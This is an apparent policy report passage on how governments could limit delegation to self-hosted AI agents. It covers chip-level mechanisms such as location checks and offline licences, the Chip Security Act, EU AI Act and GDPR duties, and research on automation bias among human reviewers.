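Some counterparties are much better placed than others to check for a licence. Banks already have to identify their customers and keep records. Public registries and tax offices can set conditions for using their websites. Large marketplaces have the engineers to verify credentials, but they earn money when agents buy things and may not want to turn agents away. A small supplier that receives an email asking for a corrected bill has no easy way to tell who wrote it and little reason to care.

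Much of the agent's work never reaches a counterparty. If it recommends paying for thirty-six chairs and the clerk simply enters the payment, the bank sees an ordinary payment by a person, although the agent effectively made the decision. An agent that chose which employees to dismiss would be just as hard to detect from outside if a manager signed the letters. An inspector would have to look inside the firm to find out who decided.

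### Drones, televisions and rifles

Governments have long licensed or registered privately owned equipment, with very uneven results. Since December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required owners to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. By late 2024, the register had roughly 800,000 entries, but that figure does not show what share of owners complied, because it leaves out those who never registered. A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone they own, so the FAA does not have to count drones. Agent licences could work the same way, with one licence for each firm.

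In March 2024 the FAA began enforcing another rule, Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier, their location and the location of the operator or take-off point. Manufacturers build the transmitter into new drones, so many buyers comply without doing anything. The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2024 that the police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. Privately run agents broadcast nothing comparable. The developers of a program such as OpenClaw could add an identifier that was on by default, and many firms would probably leave it on, but anyone could remove it because the code is public.

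Compliance with Britain's television licence is better measured. Households need a licence to watch live television, and the BBC estimated that about 11% of those that needed one in 2023–24 did not have it. The BBC's collectors can look for evaders without seeing what each household watches. They start from a list of addresses, write to those without a licence and send inspectors to some of them. The list is useful because most households need a licence, so it makes sense to write to an address without one. From 1967 to 2013, shops also had to report who bought television sets.

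New York State had far less success registering rifles. It required owners of rifles it classed as assault weapons to register them by April 2014. By mid-2015, owners had registered about 44,000, while a gun-industry group estimated that there were around a million in the state. The group opposed the law and its estimate may be high, but even if the number was 250,000, fewer than one in five were registered. Many owners rejected the law, and some feared that registration would lead to confiscation.

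Firms that use agents would probably behave more like television owners than rifle owners. The wholesaler has a registered address, files accounts and needs a bank account to operate. An authority could write to every firm above a certain size and ask it to get a licence or declare that it runs no agents, with penalties for a false answer. However, a television licence doesn't limit how much a household can watch, while an agent licence that required a clerk to approve every payment would cost the wholesaler part of a salary each year. Many firms might register willingly and then ignore the condition, and the register would still show them as compliant.

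## Could chips already sold be made to restrict AI use?

If the wholesaler lost its licence to run an agent, its graphics card would keep working, and the regulator would need a bank or an inspector to notice. A chip that slowed drastically without a current permit would solve that problem. Engineers have designed such chips, and others that would report their location or how much they compute, but nobody has built the strongest versions. An update could add weaker versions of these controls to some data-centre chips already in use, if their owners agreed to install it. Gaming cards, which matter most for privately run agents, are the hardest to restrict this way.

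### What a chip could report or prevent

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a function in AI hardware that serves a policy goal, such as transparency. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, from inspecting data centres to disabling chips remotely. It draws on reports from the research organisation RAND and from CNAS.

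**Location checks** measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up.

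Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. In the wholesaler's case, the network would only confirm that the card was in the wholesaler's office, which is not in dispute.

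**Remote attestation** proves that a chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip at the factory. The chip later measures its own firmware and signs the result with that key, and a verifier compares the result with the expected value. Some chips can also run programs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. In time, the wholesaler might use such a chip to prove to its bank that its agent's program includes a step where a clerk approves payments. That would help an honest firm show that it complies, but it would not rule out a second card in the back office running a different program.

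**Offline licences** are digital permits that expire. The chip generates a random number, the owner passes it to a licensing authority, and the authority signs it. The number changes each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old permit. In the scheme RAND describes, a chip without a current licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. A gaming card that could generate at most 130 tokens a second would then generate 1.3, and a 500-token email would take more than six minutes.

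Petrie, whose work Ansari also reviews, has designed circuits for a stricter version. Thousands of small blocks spread across the chip would each disable part of it when the licence ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%. An offline licence would let a regulator revoke permission even on a machine that nobody else can see, but doing so would also stop everything else the owner does with the chip.

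**Metering** counts the arithmetic a chip performs. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, and RAND suggests adding logic that compares the counts with a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest kind of meter and the easiest to defeat, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and left them accessible through firmware.

**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG)** would combine these functions. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a second processor and the AI chip inside an enclosure that detects tampering. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the second processor, which could count computation, record which data the chip used, and block work that broke a rule. By accounting for all of the chip's work, it could also prove that the chip had not been used for something, such as training in March. If someone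 broke in, the device would erase its keys and could blow tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari adds that there is no published figure for how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

| Mechanism | What it can show or prevent | Ansari's rating | What it could reveal about the invoice agent |
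|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Near-term, if done in software | Where it runs |
| Remote attestation | The chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | Near-term with existing commercial features; needs research to withstand determined attackers | At most, which program runs on that chip |
| Offline licence | The chip slows or stops without a permit | Needs research | Whether its owner has a permit |
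| Metering | How much computation the chip has done | Needs research | Roughly how much it works |
| FlexHEG | Records or blocks work according to rules | Needs research | Which model or program it runs |

Ansari assigned these ratings himself from published work, so companies may have unpublished designs that are further along.

None of the mechanisms would reveal whether a clerk had approved a payment, because the approval step is in an ordinary program, which usually runs on the computer's main processor, not on the graphics card. A chip could enforce an approval rule only if the whole agent ran in a protected area and the bank accepted payments from nowhere else. Even then, the bank would do most of the enforcing. Hardware controls are better suited to limiting how much computing someone may do, or who may do it.

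### What an update could add to older chips

A software or firmware update can use only the circuits a chip already has, so its effect depends on the type of hardware.

| Hardware | What an update could add | What would need new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Future data-centre chips | Any rule that the designers have prepared the chip to enforce | Nothing, if the designers include the right circuits in time |
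| Data-centre chips in use | Location checks, reports on firmware and workload, perhaps a simple licence check | A sealed enclosure, a second processor, licence blocks spread through the chip |
| Consumer cards, laptops and phones | Voluntary reports, or a software limit that owners could avoid | Reliable protection against an owner who has the device at home |

Of the older chips, the H100 is the best suited to having restrictions added after sale. It has a secret key installed at the factory, and it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature before starting. New firmware could use those features to check the chip's location. But Nvidia designed them to keep cloud customers' work separate, and RAND warns that they do not protect the chip from physical attack. A firmware update cannot add a tamper-proof case to a chip already in use.

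The owner also has to install the update. A graphics card runs its existing firmware until someone updates it, and an agent that already pays invoices can keep doing so without anything more from Nvidia. If the new version contained a restriction, the wholesaler would have a good reason to keep the old one. Nvidia could bundle the restriction with security fixes or support for newer models, or make its warranty depend on installing the update. Such pressure works well on a cloud company that wants to buy next year's chips, but it would have less effect on a firm that bought one card and is happy with it.

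Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, works only with the owner's cooperation. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, the program is read-only and can use attestation to check each chip's firmware daily. It supports the company's last three generations of data-centre chips, although attestation does not cover the oldest, which includes the H100. The list of supported chips does not include gaming cards.

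When Nvidia first announced its monitoring software, it called the software optional and said its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it.

Nvidia has since made the service compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all specialist AI cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has not disclosed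 any penalties for refusing. For comparison, the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers alone by May, although none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A manufacturer can impose monitoring on chips it has already sold if the buyer wants to keep buying from it. Such a scheme might cover the machines the wholesaler rents, since a cloud company owns them, but it would not cover the wholesaler's own gaming card.

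A limit would have to bind all of the many companies that make laptops and phones. Phone makers have the most control, because they decide which operating system the device runs and often which apps people can install. Ansari sees some potential for monitoring inference through the protected areas in Arm processors, which most phones use. However, he also cites tests that have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of small devices. A firm could also avoid the monitoring by running its agent on something other than a phone.

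### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to passing a law, the Chip Security Act, that would require some form of chip tracking to stop smugglers taking advanced AI chips to China and other countries under export controls. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

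The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gives the department a year from enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would appear to apply to a used chip resold within Malaysia but not to a chip that a firm in Ohio buys from an American shop.

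ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version of the bill a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. News reports often describe the bill in stricter terms, as a tracking mandate. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for instance, says that chipmakers would have to track their processors and report suspected diversion.

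A draft that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted the previous year lists acceptable methods, including audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and timed messages from a server. Under that approach, someone could comply by counting the chips in a warehouse. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" audits without saying they must be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

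Even the strictest version would cover only where a chip is, not how its owner uses it. A European wholesaler could run an unsupervised agent on an exported chip and pass every check. The Act would matter for limits on delegation mainly because later controls could build on it. Once chips can prove their location, a manufacturer could make them stop working in forbidden places, which Brass and Aarne call region locking. A government might then add conditions on use.

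Other governments are wary of chips that a foreign government can switch off, because such chips would undo the independence they seek from open weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require approval from most or all of a group of governments. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favours safeguards in chips because they could let countries keep using open weights, but acknowledges that older hardware is a problem.

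### Why inference is harder to restrict than training

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, while a small model can run on a single card. A model with 27 billion weights performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 54 billion in total. The wholesaler's agent, handling 200 invoices and 10 million tokens a day, would perform about 5.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations daily. At that rate, it would take around 50,000 years to reach the EU's training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

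A meter with a much lower threshold would also catch other users. A top gaming card can perform about 100 trillion operations a second, so it could do the agent's daily work in about an hour and a half at full speed. A teenager who played games all evening might exceed that amount. Ansari cites Puri, who found that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with small AI models would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

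Electricity use reveals when someone is training a model but not when they are running a single agent. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A gaming card at maximum power uses 13.8 kilowatt-hours a day, less than a fan heater left on all day. Satellites can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre, but not from a card under a desk.

Training also requires fast connections between chips, which must keep exchanging results. One proposal that Ansari describes would limit traffic to less than a gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips. That might slow a large training run, but an agent on a single card sends nothing to other cards. A firm that wanted a thousand agents could run them on a thousand unconnected cards.

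Inspectors could try to recognise AI work from its pattern of power use and memory traffic. Researchers have built classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but tested them on machines whose users were not trying to hide anything. If 20 of every 1,000 home computers ran business agents, a classifier that spotted them equally well would find 19 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 computers. Recognising unauthorised use is harder still, since the same model on the same card might be summarising a novel or approving an invoice.

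Training is also becoming harder to detect. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet lines. The machines in one project exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. He warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if such methods keep improving, although nobody has shown that these methods can produce models as good as the best ones.

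Inference is easier to control on the largest models than on small ones, because the largest models do not fit on a gaming card. A licence built into new data-centre chips could therefore reach private users of the best open-weight models. Users who refused the licence would have to use older servers or smaller models. The wholesaler would hardly notice the difference, but a firm that wanted an agent to write complex software probably would.

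### What happened to Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has tried once before to stop people using its gaming cards for a particular kind of work. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers could not get them. That February, Nvidia launched a card that detected when it was mining Ethereum, the most popular currency to mine, and halved its speed. The company later added the limiter to other new cards, but not to those it had already sold.

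Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on the first card. Over the following year, programmers gradually recovered more of the lost speed, and by May 2022 miners could download a program that restored nearly all of it. Ethereum stopped relying on mining that September, and Nvidia then dropped the limiter.

Mining should have been easier to restrict than inference because it repeats one well-known calculation. Nvidia's limiter still lasted barely a year, since one group's solution worked for everyone who downloaded it. A physical attack, by contrast, must be repeated on each chip, and Ansari points out that even a government could not afford to open and alter thousands of them. A licence checked by circuits throughout the chip would therefore be much harder to defeat than the limiter, unless the design had a flaw that software could exploit.

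Legal penalties could also make a difference. Miners risked little by removing the limiter, but a wholesaler caught using an unlocking program might be fined. Ansari argues that to control businesses, a protection only needs to make cheating cost more than complying. If the unlocking program is free, nearly all of that cost would have to come from the expected penalty, and someone would still have to find the program on the wholesaler's computer.

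### How fast would new chips replace old ones?

A mandate for new chips would gradually make old ones less important. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's chips, and every new chip carries the mechanism. After three years, capacity would be about 12 times what it was at the start (2.3 × 2.3 × 2.3). If none of the old chips wore out, they would make up about 8% of it.

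Meanwhile, better models and software would let the old chips do more. If the computation needed for a given task fell by two-thirds each year, the same chips could do 27 times as much of that task after three years.

| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capacity (start = 100) | 100 | 230 | 529 | 1,217 |
| Unmodified chips | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
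| Unmodified share | 100% | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| Amount of a fixed task that unmodified chips can do | 1× | 3× | 9× | 27× |

The estimate that efficiency triples each year may be too low. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would have cut the price only about eightfold over that period. Hardware prices falling about 30% a year explain only another factor of two, though thinner profit margins may explain some of the rest.

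The 8% share matters more for a limit on training the most advanced models. Developers compete with rivals whose computing power is growing, and a scattered collection of old chips would fall further behind each year. The share also matters for a limit on total delegation if demand for AI work grows as fast as capacity. Unmodified chips could then do only about 8% of the work, so the mechanism could slow the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe even if it restricted none of the old chips.

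For a ban on a particular task, the factor of 27 matters more, because the number of invoices in the economy will not grow nearly as fast as computing power. After three years of efficiency gains, a card that handles the wholesaler's 200 invoices today could handle 5,400. If handling all of a country's invoices would take 5% of its chips today, it would take less than 0.2% of those same chips after the three years. The old chips could then process every invoice in the country without supervision, even though they made up only 8% of the country's computing capacity.

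The three years would begin only when the new chips went on sale. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues at CNAS that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If development took three years, the world would have 12 times today's capacity, all of it in unmodified chips, before the first replacement was sold. Ansari also expects governments' leverage over manufacturers to weaken between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

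The calculation also assumes that the mandate covers every new chip. If it exempted consumer hardware, and that hardware made up a tenth of new capacity, the unmodified share would be about 17% after three years and would never fall below 10%. The exempt chips would include the gaming cards and laptops that people are most likely to buy for private agents.

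## What must a firm do by law when it runs the model itself?

A government can require the wholesaler to keep a clerk involved in its payments, even though no chip on sale today can force it to. The EU's AI Act already does something like this for certain uses of AI. Its duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for, so they still apply when a firm runs the model on its own machine. But the Act leaves most ordinary business uses alone, probably including the invoice agent. For limits on delegation, that may matter more than the difficulty of seeing what runs on private hardware.

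### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

The Act puts most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions as they stand after the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that took effect in July 2026. A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority". The definition sets no condition on who owns the hardware. The European Commission's November 2026 guidelines on labelling AI content tie the term to responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the guidelines add that this "does not necessarily require technical control". The wholesaler is therefore a deployer whether its agent runs in a remote data centre or on a computer in its own office.

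Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is its maker, not the company that hosts a model. A maker that doesn't sell the system still counts as its provider if it puts the system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

If the wholesaler adds the program, tools and instructions to an open-weight model, the wholesaler has developed the AI system, and Alibaba or Google has supplied only the model.

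It is not certain that the Act covers systems a company builds purely for itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives arguments that it does, based partly on the words "own use". But the Act never states this or defines "supply", and he calls the question open. Ansari overstates Pistillo's claim by citing him as having established that the Act applies with narrow exceptions. Pistillo mainly discusses AI companies that use their own unreleased models, where an exemption for scientific research complicates the question. That exemption would not help a furniture wholesaler, which would be a deployer in any case.

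*Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to companies, notes that many AI rules do not yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones. It also warns that a company that hosts a model itself may have no outside host that has promised to cover its losses.

### What the open-source exemption leaves out

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act, unless someone markets them or puts them "into service as high-risk AI systems". The exemption also doesn't cover systems used for practices the Act bans or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. A firm that builds a high-risk system is therefore not covered by the exemption, even if every part is free and open-source.

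Many open-weight models may not qualify as open source. Cooley points out that their licences often restrict commercial use or forbid using the model to train a competitor, which ordinary open-source licences do not. Developers of open-source general-purpose models have a separate exemption from some documentation duties, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. That exemption does not cover a firm that downloads the model and uses it to choose staff.

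### A self-hosted agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the wholesaler advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 300 applications. An agent running on the wholesaler's gaming graphics card reads and scores the CVs, rejects 280 applicants and gives the director a list of the other 20.

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters may overrule it, because its scores are a main input to their decisions. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* state that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human check. A firm also cannot avoid it by splitting the job among several linked agents. The draft dates from May 2026 and would not bind a court even in its final form.

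Smaller hiring tasks can be exempt. The wholesaler could let an agent schedule interviews or sort CVs into a searchable database without taking on the high-risk duties, since neither task affects who gets the job.

If the wholesaler built the screening agent itself, it probably has both sets of duties.

| Duty | Who has it | What it means for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, test the system and document it | Provider | It has to do this with little information about how the model was trained |
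| Build in ways to oversee and stop the system | Provider | Its program needs a way to overrule a score and halt the agent |
| Assess whether the system meets the rules | Provider | It checks its own work, because hiring systems need no outside assessor |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | Deployer | The director, or someone with the authority to overrule the agent, has to do it |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Deployer | It must keep all of them, since no hosting company holds any |
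| Tell applicants about the system | Deployer | It can put a notice on the application form |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Deployer | It has to help with an investigation |

These duties are less strict than a sign-off rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and that they can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stop the system. The Act does not require anyone to approve each rejection. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, with exceptions for police and border control. The Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" but lets the deployer decide how to organise their work.

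The wholesaler might instead write no software and tell a ready-made agent program to rank the applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* says a user can become a provider by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The wholesaler's instruction could do this. But under the draft guidelines, a program is high-risk from the start if its documentation presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The program's maker would then be the provider and the wholesaler only the deployer, so the division of duties could depend on documentation written by volunteers.

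Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing on the information and help the supplier will give. The rule exempts free and open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models". Read literally, it requires a wholesaler that builds its screening agent on Qwen to have an agreement with Alibaba, which has little reason to negotiate with everyone who downloads its weights. A lawyer could argue that publishing the weights does not make Alibaba a supplier to everyone who downloads them. If that argument failed, the wholesaler would struggle to comply, however fairly its agent treated applicants.

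### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed them. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other Annex III uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Article 111, a system already in service when the rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The European Commission's draft gives the old cut-off of August 2026, which presumably moves with the new start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus also clarified who benefits from this grace period.

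Self-hosting could make the grace period last longer. A hosting company may replace its models every few months, whereas downloaded weights stay the same until their owner changes them. If the wholesaler set up its screening agent in November 2027 and left it unchanged, the wholesaler might avoid the high-risk duties for as long as the agent remained useful.

### The invoice agent and the home user

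The invoice agent is probably not high-risk. The list in Annex III is exhaustive and does not include paying furniture suppliers. Credit checks are on the list, but the draft guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies. The Act therefore does not require the wholesaler to have a person oversee the agent as it pays 200 invoices a day.

Two minor duties may still apply, though neither limits what the agent may decide. The wholesaler must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since the Omnibus it does not have to guarantee any particular level. Because the agent emails suppliers, the wholesaler may also have to design it to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A line at the bottom of each email might be enough.

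The classification could change if the wholesaler gave the agent another job, even with the same model, card and program. For example, if the wholesaler used the agent's records to score clerks on their speed and assign them work, the agent would probably fall under the employment heading.

Private individuals have even fewer duties, because Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' duties. Someone whose agent pays the household's electricity bill is exempt, but a self-employed designer whose agent sends invoices to clients is not, because that is professional use. The exemption probably matters little for total delegation, since most paid work is professional by definition.

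### Rules against decisions by AI alone

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to a limit on delegation than the AI Act does. Article 22, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

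This right would protect the 280 applicants whom nobody at the wholesaler considered. It already applies, no matter whose computer made the decision.

Courts have made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, the agent's ranking might count as the decision even if the director signs the rejection letters. In the same year, a Dutch appeal court heard a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was not much more than symbolic. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that people can demand an understandable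 explanation of how a system used their data to reach its result. A firm cannot refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret.

But Article 22 protects only people, so a supplier that is a limited company cannot rely on it. A self-employed carpenter could in principle, but having an invoice queried over four missing chairs is hardly a significant effect. The GDPR therefore covers the invoice agent little better than the AI Act does.

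California's 2026 legislation, which targets dismissals decided by AI alone, covers a narrower set of decisions than Article 22. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that its notice requirements applied even to harmless tools.

California also has privacy rules on automated decisions about matters such as hiring, dismissal and loans. From January 2027, businesses above certain size or data thresholds must tell people about such systems and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This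 test is a useful model for a sign-off rule because it sets out what the clerk has to do, and a clerk who only clicked "approve" would fail it.

### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Experiments suggest that people often follow automated advice even when it is wrong. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs. He gave some of them AI recommendations and randomly varied how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the CVs less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each CV and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically.

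*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) tested whether reviewers would correct a biased system. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations from CVs matched for quality. Without AI, or with advice that favoured no group, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. Participants were not risking their own company's money or reputation, so managers making real hires might be more careful.

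Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough to make review dependable. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

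People may defer to advice whether it comes from a person or a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people especially trust machines, but it does not show that they would catch a machine's errors.

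Records from real offices are consistent with this. Polish job centres once used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The algorithm might have been right in most of the other cases, but staff also reported having little time and fearing trouble with their superiors if they changed a result.

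The AI Act calls this tendency automation bias, but Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. An overseer can know about the bias and still approve bad decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming the bias in the Act. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

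Sign-off rules can still help despite these results, because the quality of a review depends partly on how a firm organises it. Checking 200 invoices at three minutes each takes ten hours and needs more than one clerk, while at ten seconds each it takes 33 minutes. An inspector could tell from the approval times how long the wholesaler's clerk spent on each invoice, provided the bank or another outsider recorded them. The inspector could also require the wholesaler to slip a few false invoices into the queue and report how many the clerk caught. Both checks work the same way wherever the model runs.

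### How a self-hosted agent might come to light

A self-hosting wholesaler would mostly answer to a national regulator. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, the systems those makers build on their own models, and AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities cover other AI systems. In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers, including more than 30 that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

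National authorities can demand documents and enter business premises without warning. Under the AI Act, they can fine a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties as a deployer. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. If the wholesaler had a turnover of €25 million, its maximum fine would be €750,000. The Act requires each country to give its authorities enough qualified staff but sets no minimum number.

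The number of staff would matter a great deal if inspectors chose firms at random. Suppose a country has 20,000 firms that screen applicants with AI and 20 inspectors, each of whom completes 25 inspections a year. They would visit 500 firms a year, so each firm could expect an inspection once every 40 years. Even if every visit uncovered the violation and led to the maximum fine, the wholesaler's expected penalty would be €18,750 a year, which is probably less than the cost of a clerk.

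Regulators more often learn of violations from the people involved. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority under the AI Act, or use the GDPR to ask whether the wholesaler made an automated decision and how. Complaining is easier when the firm has notified applicants about its agent, which a firm hiding its agent won't do. An applicant might still become suspicious if a rejection arrived in the middle of the night, minutes after the application.

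Employees know more about what the agent does. A clerk who used to approve payments and no longer does would know that the agent now acts alone, and so would whoever maintains the computer. Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers' representatives before it uses a high-risk system on its staff. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. A second EU law protects whistleblowers and requires firms with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel for reports, so the wholesaler, with sixty staff, would need one.

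External auditors are the most likely to notice the invoice agent, because they often check who can authorise payments. But an auditor who found that the agent pays invoices on its own would have no breach of the AI Act to report, and could only object that the wholesaler's controls against fraud and error were weak.

### How much the law itself leaves out

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that firms can develop and use most AI systems without additional legal obligations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the tasks firms delegate are high-risk under the Act, and that a fifth of all firms successfully hide their agents. The oversight duties would then miss 1% of delegated tasks because of hiding and 95% because they are not high-risk. At that rate of hiding, hiding would become the larger gap only if more than 83% of delegated tasks were high-risk.

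Legislators can widen a law's scope more easily than they can find hidden agents. If they extended the oversight duties to every business task, the gap in scope would close, but the gap from hidden agents would grow to 20%. It might grow further, because more firms would have a reason to hide their agents.

The AI Act was not designed for such an extension, so the EU would probably need a new law. The Commission can add high-risk uses by itself, but only within the eight areas listed in Annex III and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paying suppliers fits none of those areas, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about total delegation, which is not a risk that any single system poses.

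According to its introduction, the Act also prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems on their own unless it explicitly allows them to. Article 2(11) does allow national laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI, so a country could probably require a human decision before any dismissal. A rule that a clerk must approve an AI agent's payment for chairs would be harder to defend, unless it applied to all large payments, whether or not AI prepared them.

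## Would liability and compulsory insurance deter unsupervised automation?

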